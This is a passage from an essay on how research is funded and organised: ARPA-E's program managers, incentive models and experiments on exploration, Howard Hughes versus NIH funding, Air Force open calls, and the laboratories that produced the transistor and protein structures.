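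Once the agency has selected a team, they negotiate a budget and a series of milestones. A storage team might have to show within a year that a small test cell survives a certain number of charges. Teams report every quarter. If a team misses a milestone, its manager can allow more time, change the goal, move money or end the project. Each team also gets an adviser on bringing the technology to market. Young companies from university laboratories told the committee that this advice worked well for them, while companies with commercial experience got little from it.

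Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the four elements work much better together than separately. A manager who takes a chance on a controversial proposal needs the power to stop it if it goes badly, and capable people may not take the job without real authority. If they are right, an agency that let its staff overrule reviewers but then left projects alone for three years could do worse than ordinary peer review. Nobody had tested their hypothesis when they wrote.

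They also report that $100 per kilowatt-hour became the benchmark for the whole storage industry. The manager's choice of target influenced the industry, but that doesn't mean GRIDS projects brought the cost down. Grist, a climate news site, credits much of the later fall in lithium-ion battery prices to China's huge investment in manufacturing.

### Which proposals the managers chose

Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015 for 33 programs with a specific technical goal. About three reviewers rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on potential impact, scientific merit, team qualifications and management plan. Program managers selected 31 percent of the proposals.

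To estimate which proposals peer review would have funded, the researchers ranked each program's proposals by average score and set the cut-off at the number the manager had funded. ARPA-E's electric car battery program, for example, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest score. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent had scored below the cut-off. The share was 52 percent when the researchers ranked proposals by their lowest score and 47 percent when they used the highest.

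The managers still gave some weight to the reviewers' scores. If their choices had been unrelated to the scores, about 69 percent of the selected projects would have come from below the line. A proposal's chance of selection rose by about 19 percentage points for each extra point in its average score, compared with 47 percentage points if the agency had followed the ranking.

Managers also favored proposals on which the reviewers disagreed. Suppose two proposals both average 3.5, but one gets 3.5 from all three reviewers while the other gets 5, 3.5 and 2. They would tie in a ranking by average score, but Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that an ARPA-E manager was about 20 percentage points more likely to fund the second. This result is somewhat fragile, since it loses statistical significance when they leave out proposals with fewer than three reviews. They also found that a high top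 score improved a proposal's chances even after allowing for its typical score, whereas a low bottom score did little harm. This finding gets stronger when they leave out the same proposals.

This preference makes sense for an agency that expects a few successes to make up for many failures. Earlier research had found that reviewers give novel proposals lower scores, and averaging the scores makes it hard for one enthusiastic reviewer to save an idea that others find strange. Managers can also consider how projects fit together. Several said they deliberately funded different technical approaches to the same target, which an outside reviewer who reads only a handful of proposals cannot do.

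Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were also more likely to get funding than others in the same program with the same average score. But only 2 percent of reviews used the word, and it was one of 15 that the researchers tested, so this finding deserves less weight than the ones about scores.

Choosing differently is useful only if the projects turn out at least as well. By the end of 2015, 45 percent of the finished projects had produced a scientific publication, 42 percent a patent application, and 32 percent some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference between projects above and below the line. The main exception was that when projects were ranked by lowest score, those below the line were about 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The critics may have been right about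 some of them. But Goldstein and Kearney made 15 such comparisons, and chance alone could easily produce one or two apparent differences.

With only 165 projects, the study could have missed a sizable gap. The data are consistent with low-scoring projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a publication. The researchers also could not see what happened to high-scoring proposals that the managers turned down. A manager who funded a low-scoring proposal presumably saw something good in it, so its success doesn't mean that low-scoring proposals in general do as well as high-scoring ones. (Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding, as the paper discloses.) The study is good evidence that managers built a riskier portfolio without obviously worse short-term results, but it doesn't show whether that portfolio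 was better than the one the reviewers would have chosen.

### Extending and ending projects

Goldstein and Kearney also studied what ARPA-E managers did after awarding the money. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) reports that managers changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Azoulay and colleagues add that extensions and budget increases were more common than cuts, and that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Across the 165 projects in the selection study, the average length grew from a planned 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award grew from $2.1 million to $2.4 million.

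Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce publications, patents or other early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. The managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts could have stopped teams just before they had something to publish. These explanations are hard to separate without letting some struggling projects continue.

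It matters which explanation is right, because the value of being able to end projects depends on how well early results predict success. Suppose an agency starts ten projects that cost $1 million a year for three years, each with a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough, so it can expect one breakthrough on average. After a year the manager ends four of them, which frees $8 million, enough for about 2.7 new projects of the same kind. If the four had no chance of success and the expected breakthrough was always going to come from the other six, the expected number rises to about 1.27. If the first-year results were uninformative, the four projects were as promising as the rest, and the expected number falls to about 0.87.

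Physics Today reports that an ARPA-E manager can quickly end a project that isn't progressing, and that failure rates should be higher than in the Energy Department's less risky programs. For a battery, a year of laboratory work may give good evidence of whether the chemistry is hopeless. In a field where nobody knows what early progress looks like, a go/no-go review could easily end the wrong projects.

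### How ARPA-E's projects compare with others

The National Academies committee that assessed ARPA-E in 2017 named three features as important: a director who backs the staff and understands the technology, managers with real authority, and active management of projects. But it wrote that an agency could fail with these features or succeed without them. It did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis or compare ARPA-E with other uses of the money, because the data for that did not exist.

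Azoulay and colleagues cite a comparison of ARPA-E with the Energy Department's other branches, which divide sharply into basic and applied research. ARPA-E awards led to patents more often than similar awards from those branches, and to publications at least as often. They were also more likely to lead to both, which suggests that ARPA-E's teams were doing science and engineering together.

In a 2020 study, Goldstein and other colleagues compared 25 startups that had won ARPA-E funding in 2010 with rejected applicants, startups funded by a related government program, and other young clean-energy companies. The ARPA-E startups patented more than each of the three groups and did better in business than the rejected applicants. But they had no significant advantage over the other clean-energy startups in raising venture capital, surviving, or reaching a sale or stock market listing. With only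 25 companies, a modest advantage would be hard to detect. An ARPA-E spokesperson also objected, in Physics Today, that the comparison left out startups that grew from university research the agency had funded. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a research manager can help a team solve a technical problem, but a new energy company then needs a lot of capital and has to compete with established suppliers almost at once.

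A second official evaluation, published in August 2026, was very favorable. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that ARPA-E had by then given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, and that at least 173 companies had formed as a result. Grist puts later funding at more than $20 billion and the number of patents at more than 1,400. In about 40 percent of cases, other companies followed an ARPA-E team into the same technology. Successes include Fervo, which makes electricity from deep geothermal wells and went public in 2026, and Form Energy, whose iron-air batteries can store power for several days.

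The evaluators again compared winners with losing applicants and found that companies with an ARPA-E award later received more patents and follow-on funding (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). But managers try to pick companies that will succeed, so winners should do better even if the award itself made no difference. ARPA-E also paid for the evaluation, which Congress had required. The National Academies (2026) disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised an investment firm with stakes in the agency's field, and the other supervised people with current ARPA-E funding. The National Academies considered both conflicts unavoidable because it wanted members with that experience.

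None of these studies compares managers with peer reviewers given the same budget. An agency could make that comparison fairly cheaply by splitting one program's budget in half, with one half going to the highest-scoring proposals and a manager allocating the other. Azoulay and colleagues suggest related tests, such as varying how long managers serve, how often they review projects and how long projects last.

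### Managers as builders of research communities

Deciding who talks to whom may be a more important part of the job than choosing among proposals. Erica Fuchs, one of Azoulay's co-authors, studied DARPA partly through interviews with its program managers and concluded that they influence technology this way, which she calls "embedded network governance". A manager asks military officers what they need, then brings scientists together, sometimes flying in a small group for a day of brainstorming, to find research that might help. The manager funds people from different fields to work on related parts of the problem and has them present their results to each other every quarter. One manager told Fuchs that the job was to get communities together "that don't naturally talk" and see what came of it.

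The contract for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, shows how much discretion a program manager can have. Robert Taylor chose a team that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman over Raytheon, a large defense contractor, because he thought the smaller team was a better "cultural fit". A panel scoring written proposals would have had trouble defending that reason, or learning enough about the people to consider it.

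Some evidence beyond interviews supports Fuchs's account. MIT researchers with DARPA funding were more likely to start working with new collaborators than those funded by other agencies. DARPA managers may have introduced them, or DARPA may attract scientists who like new collaborations. The interviews also have a weakness, because former managers are likely to think well of managers.

If Fuchs is right, counting the patents from each project misses part of what a program does. A storage program could miss its cost target and still bring together chemists and power engineers who keep working with each other afterward. But anyone can defend a failed program this way, and the claim is difficult to check.

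This way of working also depends on trust. Researchers tell managers about unpublished ideas before a program exists, and they may later compete for its funding with others at the same meetings. If a manager passes those ideas on carelessly, researchers will stop sharing them and the agency will have fewer ideas to build programs from.

### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues recommend the ARPA model only for research that meets three conditions. The research should have a clear practical mission, the technology should be at an early stage with a lot of room to improve, and something should be keeping private companies from developing it themselves.

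The second condition relies on the S-curve, which describes how a technology's performance tends to improve with effort. Progress is slow while the idea is new, speeds up once researchers learn what works, and slows again as the technology approaches its limits. The ARPA model suits the beginning of the curve, where experts disagree and an informed manager may notice an approach that others have missed. An established technology needs steady refinement, which the company that sells it usually has the knowledge and incentive to provide. Research with no application in view is also a poor fit, because a manager would have no basis for choosing one project over another.

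As for the third condition, a good idea in energy can fail because investors won't pay for a full-size plant, and a defense company may be unable to sell a secret invention outside defense. In drug development, by contrast, a startup can take a new drug through early trials and then sell it to a large company. An ARPA-style agency would have less to add, at least for drugs that companies want to buy.

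The economist David Mowery thought DARPA also needed its single customer, the military. Azoulay and colleagues disagree, and think the clear mission matters more than the guaranteed buyer. They point out that the armed forces now buy only a small share of the world's computers and chips, yet DARPA has found ways to influence both technologies.

But the mission also needs measurable goals, including intermediate ones that let a manager track progress. This is the most demanding condition, because every later step depends on it. With a target like $100 per kilowatt-hour, a manager can reject proposals that could never reach it, set milestones that lead toward it, and notice when a team has stopped getting closer. Without a measurable target, a manager can still choose and cancel projects, but has to rely on personal judgment throughout.

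For this reason they doubted that the BRAIN Initiative, which the US government launched in 2013, was a good fit for an ARPA-style agency. Its stated goal was "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain". Nobody has a practical way to measure how much of the brain scientists understand, so a manager could not say whether a project had brought the goal 5 percent closer.

Their doubt applies to the goal as stated, but parts of the program had goals that were much easier to measure. Engineers can count how many brain cells a new probe records at once, so a manager could run a good program to build better probes, and DARPA itself was one of the initiative's first funders. But neuroscientists could then record a million cells and still not know what the activity meant. Alignment researchers face a similar difficulty when they count how often a model misbehaves in a test.

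### Copies of the model, and what agencies learn from failure

Governments have copied DARPA many times, but its working conditions are harder to copy than its name. The United States now has ARPAs for intelligence, energy, infrastructure and health, as a former acting director of ARPA-E recounts in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Britain's version, ARIA, has funded work on AI safety.

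HSARPA, the homeland security version of DARPA, is often cited as a copy that fell short. Congress created it in 2002, but its director reported to an under secretary instead of the head of the department. It was supposed to find gaps in the equipment of bodies such as the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the customs service, and fill them with new technology. People with an immediate operational problem usually want something that works soon, which leaves a manager less room to make long-term bets. The Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, also partly inspired by DARPA, shared the cost of risky research with companies, and critics attacked it for years as a subsidy to business. Congress abolished it in 2007, in the same law that authorized ARPA-E.

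In the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the administration asked to cut ARPA-E's budget from $460 million to $200 million. A program manager who promises a team three years of funding if it meets its milestones needs some confidence that the agency will still have money in the third year.

The model also depends heavily on whom the agency hires, because a poor manager can waste a whole program. ARPA-E has recruited mainly by word of mouth. In 2017 the National Academies found that 29 of the 32 managers for whom it had data were men, and recommended examining whether this reflected the pool of qualified candidates or how the agency recruited. By 2026 the agency was hiring more people late in their careers, more from national laboratories, and fewer whose experience was entirely in industry. A large majority of managers had never worked at a startup. Lowry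 reports that the evaluators wanted a deliberate hiring strategy and performance measures that reward risk-taking. An experienced manager from a national laboratory may be excellent, but an agency that hires mostly such people could gradually come to prefer the same proposals as the reviewers it can overrule.

Program managers' short terms bring in fresh ideas, but they also make it easy for an agency to forget what it has learned. Azoulay and colleagues point out that each program is largely isolated and that its failure may not affect the manager's next job. The person who chose a technology has usually left by the time anyone knows whether it worked. Support contractors at ARPA-E help hand programs over to new managers, and former managers stay in touch, but neither replaces a record of what went wrong.

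The evaluators in 2026 recommended that ARPA-E do more to measure and share the lessons of projects that missed their milestones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Are We Guessing Well or Knowing Well?* (2026) argues more broadly that people know much less about DARPA's failed bets than about its successes, and even less about other agencies that tried the same approach. This weakens one of the main arguments for funding risky research, that failures teach people what doesn't work. A team learns something from its own failed battery project, but other chemists may repeat the mistake if nobody tells them about it.

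A useful record would also distinguish between kinds of failure. Natron Energy, which ARPA-E funded to develop sodium-ion batteries, announced plans for a $1.4 billion factory in 2024 and shut down the following year. According to Grist, investors had lost interest as the market for electric vehicles weakened. A researcher who knew only that the company had closed might conclude that the chemistry was bad, and an agency that recorded only a missed commercial milestone would encourage the same mistake.

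## Do researchers achieve more when they choose their own direction?

A program manager who can end a project at its first missed milestone also influences which projects researchers propose. Researchers who expect to lose their funding after an early failure have a reason to propose work they are fairly sure will succeed. The earlier calculation about ending four of ten projects left out this effect, because it was based on researchers proposing the same ten projects either way.

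Some funders instead pick scientists they trust, support them for years and let them choose both their goals and their methods. The evidence for these two freedoms is different. Economists have a fairly good theory of why it helps to let scientists choose how to reach a goal the funder has set. The benefit of letting them choose the goal as well is harder to judge, because a scientist may do excellent work on something the funder didn't need.

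### A known method or an untried one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) treats innovation as a choice between an established method and a new one. A researcher works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. Everyone knows the established method's success rate but can only estimate the new method's, and that estimate starts out lower. One success with the new method would raise the estimate above the established method's rate, and one failure would lower it further.

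The sensible way to explore over two periods is to try the new method first, then keep it if it succeeds and return to the established method if it fails. This lowers the chance of success in the first period but provides information for the second. Let p be the established method's success rate, e the new method's expected rate at the start, and s its expected rate after one success. Using the established method twice produces 2p successes on average. Exploring produces e + e × s + (1 − e) × p, which is larger whenever e is greater than p / (1 + s − p).

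Suppose the established method works half the time. The new method has a 50 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, it works 80 percent of the time, and otherwise it never works. Its expected success rate is therefore 40 percent at first, and 80 percent after one success, which proves it is sound. The formula gives a threshold of 0.5 / 1.3, or about 38 percent, so exploring is just worthwhile. Exploring produces an expected 0.4 successes in the first year and 0.62 in the second, for a total of 1.02, compared with 1.00 for the established method.

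The gain grows if people can use the information for longer. Over ten years, the same plan would produce about six successes instead of five. Manso adds that a team working on the same task should explore more than a person working alone, because all of its members benefit if one discovers a better method.

Whether the researcher explores depends on how the funder pays. The table shows the researcher's expected pay over two years under three schemes.

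| Pay scheme | Established method both years | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for each success | $100,000 | $102,000 |
| $100,000 for each success, but a first-year failure ends the job | $75,000 | $72,000 |
| $200,000 for a success in the second year, nothing for the first | $100,000 | $124,000 |

Under the first scheme, exploring pays only $2,000 more, so even a little extra effort to learn the new method would put the researcher off. The second scheme makes the established method the better choice, even though exploring would produce more successes if the researcher could stay. Under the third, an early failure doesn't reduce the researcher's pay, and what the researcher learns from it raises the second year's expected pay. This scheme also gives the researcher a reason to work in the first year, because someone who did nothing that year and then used the established method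 would expect $100,000, $24,000 less than someone who had tried the new one.

In Manso's full model, the funder sees results but not which method the researcher used. The cheapest contract that gets people to try a new method pays nothing for an early success, because the established method is the easiest way to get one. It can even pay a bonus for an early failure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, people who try the new method fail at first 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the established method. They succeed twice in a row 21 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent. So an early failure is better evidence that someone tried the new method than two successes are. But a bonus for failing also tempts people to do nothing, so the funder has to combine it with a larger reward for later success.

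The funder also has to make promises that people believe. If it can only commit to pay one period at a time, exploration becomes more expensive to motivate, and sometimes impossible. It may need to promise not to dismiss people even when dismissing them would later look sensible, as universities do with tenure. Manso describes how Bank of America set a target failure rate of 30 percent for a team that tested new ideas in its branches. Only 10 percent of the tests failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if its tests failed too often.

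Funders may still have reason to end some projects. In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages both idleness and exploration, so it can be useful when idleness is the bigger danger. Researchers also need prompt feedback, since they can't abandon a bad method until they know it has failed.

The model assumes that the funder and the researcher agree on what counts as a success and can see one when it happens. This assumption fits battery research better than AI alignment. The model also doesn't cover who should choose the goal.

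### The lemonade-stand experiment

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in laboratory experiments with 379 people at Harvard Business School. In the main experiment, each player ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, its price, and the color, sweetness and lemon content of the drink. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for selling in the business district and admitted to never having tried another location. The most profitable location was a school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade instead of the expensive, sour, green kind the manager had recommended. Players who moved to the school had to change at least two other things before they earned as much as they would have with the manager's strategy.

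The economists randomly assigned players to five pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Players | Selling at the school at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but low profits in the first 10 rounds end the game | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with a payment to players whose game ends early | 78 | 65% |

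Players who earned a share of the profits from the start mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. They tried other locations in 51 percent of the first ten rounds, compared with 82 percent for players whose share began in round 11. The players who started earning a share later also made the highest average profit over the whole game, even though they received no share of the profits from the first half.

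The fixed wage, the closest of the five to an unconditional fellowship, came between the two. Exploring couldn't reduce these players' pay, but they were less systematic about it, with 55 percent keeping careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent on the late-profit scheme. Some fixed-wage players recorded everything even though their pay didn't depend on results, and scientists probably care more about their research than most people care about a game about selling lemonade.

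Threatening to end the game early removed most of the benefit of the late-profit scheme. Players said the threat forced them to stay in the business district. The payment for players whose game ended early seems to have helped, but this finding is less certain because the percentages in the last two rows leave out players whose game had ended. When Ederer and Manso instead compared everyone's location after ten rounds, the difference between the two groups in those rows could have been due to chance.

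The pay scheme might also have worked as a hint, since a player who earns nothing for ten rounds could guess that there is something to find. To check, the economists showed 70 other people two of the schemes and had them roll a die for one, so they knew the choice was random. Of those who got the late-profit scheme, 69 percent ended at the school, so a hint probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

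The experiment is good evidence that pay affects how willing people are to explore. It can't show how often exploring leads to better results in real research, because the economists deliberately placed the best strategy far from the familiar one. Players also saw their exact profit after every round, while a scientist may wait years to learn whether an idea was good.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

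In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all the money into it, and it worked. When the grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

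The story comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009). It proves little by itself because of survivorship bias, so the economists compared two groups of biologists with different kinds of funding.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints scientists for about five years at a time and usually renews them at least once. The scientists can change projects at any time. For a review they submit their five best papers and a short plan, and those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant supports a particular project, typically for three to five years. NIH reviewers often want to see preliminary results before approving a grant, and they are less forgiving than the institute's reviewers when a scientist applies for renewal.

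The economists checked whether the institute was as tolerant as it claimed. About 16 percent of the investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28 percent of those who remained lost it at the second. How much investigators had published predicted who passed the second review but not who passed the first. This fits Manso's recommendation to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

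The study followed 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young scientists in the same fields, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Ordinary NIH grantees would have been a poor comparison because the institute picks scientists who are already outstanding. The prizes are too small to run a laboratory on, so the winners still depended on grants, mostly from the NIH.

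They then estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from factors such as gender, career stage, type of laboratory, earlier NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They gave more weight to prize winners who seemed likely to be appointed, and left out 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, including unrecorded differences in talent, as long as their output would have changed similarly without the appointments.

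By this method, an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent. It increased the number of papers among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The two groups performed about equally for the first few years, and their performance differed only after four or five. An evaluator who checked after three years, the length of many NIH grants, would have found almost no effect.

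The investigators also had more failures. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and found 31 to 37 percent more flops among the investigators. They regard this as a sign of greater risk-taking, and as hard to explain if the institute had simply picked future stars. But the investigators published more papers of every kind. The economists could not use changes over time to compare flops, and when they compared all papers the same way, the investigators had about 25 percent more. Flops therefore made up only a slightly larger share of the investigators' work, and the growth in very highly cited papers is much more striking.

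Some direct evidence suggests that the investigators explored more. The subject keywords on their papers were newer and overlapped about 10 percent less with those on their earlier work. When they applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners. The economists suspect that NIH reviewers dislike exploratory proposals, though they acknowledge that scientists who already have Howard Hughes money may put less effort into their applications.

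It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from freedom, because the study measures the combined effect of everything the institute provides. The institute gives its scientists generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists did. It also gives them longer appointments, detailed feedback from leading scientists and regular meetings with one another. A funder that copied only the freedom might see much less improvement.

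The other major concern is selection. The institute's judges look closely at each candidate's plans, and may recognize a scientist who is about to do something important before it shows up in any publication, which the matching cannot correct for. Even if the whole effect is real, it applies to a few dozen exceptional biologists, and the economists warn that the results may not extend to most scientists. They also warn that the feedback might get worse if the program grew much larger, because it takes so much of the reviewers' time.

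Citations are also a poor measure of goal-directed research. They show that other scientists found a paper useful or interesting, which is roughly what the institute wants, but not whether the paper brought anyone closer to a particular cure. Some current and former investigators told the economists that they had been eager to start new projects, for example by moving between Huntington's disease and autism. A Howard Hughes reviewer might welcome such a move, but a charity trying to cure the disease the scientist had left would see it as a loss.

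### The price of changing a scientist's direction

A funder can offer money for work on a specific problem, as the NIH does when it publishes calls for research on chosen topics alongside its ordinary grants. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. Myers measured how close a scientist's earlier work was to a topic by looking for the call's wording in the abstracts of their papers, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group.

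Scientists mostly responded to funding calls that were close to their existing work. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association reports that this similarity influenced their decisions much more than the amount of money offered. Getting a scientist to shift their work by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures come from the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

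At that price, a funder could either move one scientist to a slightly different topic or support about four on their existing topics. The move can still be worthwhile if the new topic is much more valuable to the funder. Targeted calls also seem to attract better applicants. The 2018 version found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal, while the published version concluded that more productive applicants may more than offset the extra cost.

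These estimates are for established scientists, who would have to learn new techniques and perhaps give up a lead over their competitors. Students who haven't specialized yet should be cheaper to attract, but a funder would have to wait for them to become experts.

### Open calls at the Air Force

The US Air Force tried a compromise in which applicants chose what to propose and the funder judged whether it was useful. The Air Force pays small companies to develop new technology through a federal program called Small Business Innovation Research. Traditionally, its staff wrote narrow topics for companies to address, such as a durable, affordable replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018, it added open calls, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

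*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of call while they ran side by side. Both used the same scoring process, in which three evaluators rated each proposal independently. The budget determined how far down the ranking the awards went, so the economists could compare companies that barely won with companies that barely lost. Their main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program.

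Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting a military contract outside the program by about 11 percentage points. Roughly one in six companies in the sample got such a contract. An open award also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by about 9. Winning an award on an agency-written topic had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though it was worth more than an open award (about $150,000 over nine months, compared with $50,000 over three). Its only apparent benefit was a better chance of winning further awards from the same program, and the statistical evidence for that was weak.

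Open calls attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, so differences in the applicants might have mattered more than the freedom to choose a topic. The economists tested this in several ways. Among 507 companies that had previously applied to agency-written topics, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the traditional program, awards on loosely worded topics led to more patents than awards on narrow ones. The size of these effects is uncertain, but most of the tests showed the same pattern.

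Howell and colleagues think open calls worked because companies knew about technologies that the Air Force didn't know it could ask for. A precise specification excludes such ideas before anyone has seen them, but a goal like ARPA-E's target price for energy storage allows them.

However, these companies had much less freedom than Howard Hughes investigators have. They had to look for a part of the Air Force that might buy their product, and Air Force evaluators scored every proposal. A later contract is also an imperfect measure of success. It is a reasonable sign of adoption, because the Air Force can only use a technology from the program by signing another contract, but the economists could not confirm that the later contract was for the same technology. A later contract also doesn't show that the Air Force got any closer to solving its most serious problems.

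Many of the winning companies were adapting something they already planned to sell to private customers, and open awards had larger relative effects outside the defense industry. An open call is therefore less promising for a problem that only the funder has. If hardly anyone is working on something similar, there may be few good ideas to collect, and the funder will have to train new researchers or pay experienced ones to change direction.

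## What kinds of laboratory have solved hard problems?

A funder can also employ researchers for years and keep them close to the people who have the problem. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) did this at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where physicists invented the transistor, a small solid device that amplifies or switches electric signals, in 1947. A modern computer contains billions of them. Advocates of new research organizations often cite Bell Labs, the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the contractor that built the first ARPANET equipment, though the three worked in quite different ways.

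### Bell Labs and the transistor

Telephone networks of the 1940s relied on vacuum tubes to amplify signals, but tubes were bulky and used a lot of power. Some physicists hoped to replace them with semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals.

*The Link Between Science and Invention: The Case of the Transistor* (Nelson, 1962) reconstructs the work from laboratory records and conversations with the staff. In 1945 the physicist William Shockley persuaded Bell's managers to put researchers on solid materials in one department. The department had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors. The semiconductor group included the theorist John Bardeen, the experimenter Walter Brattain, a physical chemist and a circuit expert. Metallurgists in another department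 supplied very pure germanium crystals.

Early reports described the project's purpose as understanding semiconductors and mentioned devices only as examples of what might follow. Bell's managers liked the project because many results would have been useful to a telephone company. Shockley wanted an amplifier, but some of his colleagues had little interest in devices.

Shockley's first design used an outside electric field to change how many electrons could move through a semiconductor. He calculated that it would amplify. In experiments in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size and sometimes in the wrong direction. Bardeen suggested that the electrons were getting stuck at the surface. While testing this idea, he and Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that a current through one increased the current through the other.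 They had made an amplifier, but it worked on a different principle from the one they had been pursuing.

To explain it, they had to consider minority carriers, such as the few positive charges that move through germanium in which most of the moving charges are negative. Specialists had known about these carriers for years but ignored them. Once Shockley saw that they mattered, he designed a better device, the junction transistor, on paper. Bell had a reliable version by 1951, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1956.

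Nobody could have listed the junction transistor as an option in 1945, because the idea for it came from the failure of the first design. Nelson found little sign of planned teamwork. The scientists talked constantly and were free to drop their work when a colleague had a more interesting problem. He thought the people doing each line of work, who often couldn't yet explain why it looked promising, could judge its prospects better than a research director.

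Bell still steered research toward the company's needs, mainly through hiring, so it had no geneticists and few organic chemists. Managers avoided forbidding topics, but a scientist who spent too long on work far from the company's interests eventually had to return to relevant topics or leave. Nelson mentions that Bell asked even Karl Jansky to change his line of research, although he had begun radio astronomy in the early 1930s by detecting radio waves from the Milky Way. The request probably made sense for a telephone company, though astronomers could reasonably regret it.

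Researchers were also supposed to stop once they had a simple working model. A separate development group took over the transistor in 1948, and by 1950 it had more people than the research group. Slamming a door could change an early transistor's performance, and Bell spent more on making transistors reliable and cheap to produce than on the research that led to them. The two groups worked in the same building, so researchers kept hearing what the engineers needed.

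All this depended on the parent company, AT&T, whose near-monopoly on American telephone service gave the laboratory secure funding. The company also used so many kinds of equipment that an advance in physics was likely to be useful somewhere. According to MIT Technology Review, the long-range goal of better components and services guided the research, and scientists had ample freedom within it. Nelson doubted that a small company could have afforded to employ expensive scientists for two years with no pressure for practical results.

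Bell may only have invented the transistor sooner than others would have. Many people in the field thought a semiconductor amplifier was possible, and Nelson believed that work at Purdue University might have led to one. In 1948 two German physicists working in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, built a device much like Bell's first transistor, apparently without knowing about it. Without Bell, somebody else would probably have built that first type within a year or two. It is harder to judge how long the junction transistor would have taken, because it needed a theorist who also wanted to build an amplifier.

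### Small groups and long problems in Cambridge

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) grew out of a small unit that Britain's Medical Research Council set up in 1947 for Max Perutz and John Kendrew. Perutz had been trying since 1937 to work out the structure of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. In 1953 he found a method that could solve the problem, and in 1959 he had a first structure. A reviewer who checked on him after three years, or after ten, would have found that he had no structure and no clear way of getting one.

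The Independent describes a laboratory with a block budget, shared equipment and teams of three to five people. The block budget meant that scientists didn't have to win a separate grant for each project, and such small teams often need help from their neighbours. The newspaper describes the time scientists had to study a problem as the most typical part of the laboratory's culture. Fred Sanger, who won Nobel Prizes in 1958 for working out the structure of insulin and in 1980 for a way to read DNA, had an unproductive period. Aaron Klug, a former director, disliked the name "Nobel factory" because "in a factory you know what you're going to make".

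The laboratory was patient, but it also cared what its scientists worked on. A later director writes in *Building for the future* that it strongly expects its staff to take on ambitious, important, long-term problems. By then 13 of its scientists had shared nine Nobel Prizes. A historical study published in *Nature*, and described in King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024), credits a clear management strategy for the laboratory's success and challenges funders' recent move away from basic science.

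Giving Perutz 22 years looks wise because he succeeded, and the LMB was unusually good at choosing people. A funder that gave researchers as much time but chose them less well would mostly spend longer funding projects that fail.

### The contractor that built the ARPANET nodes

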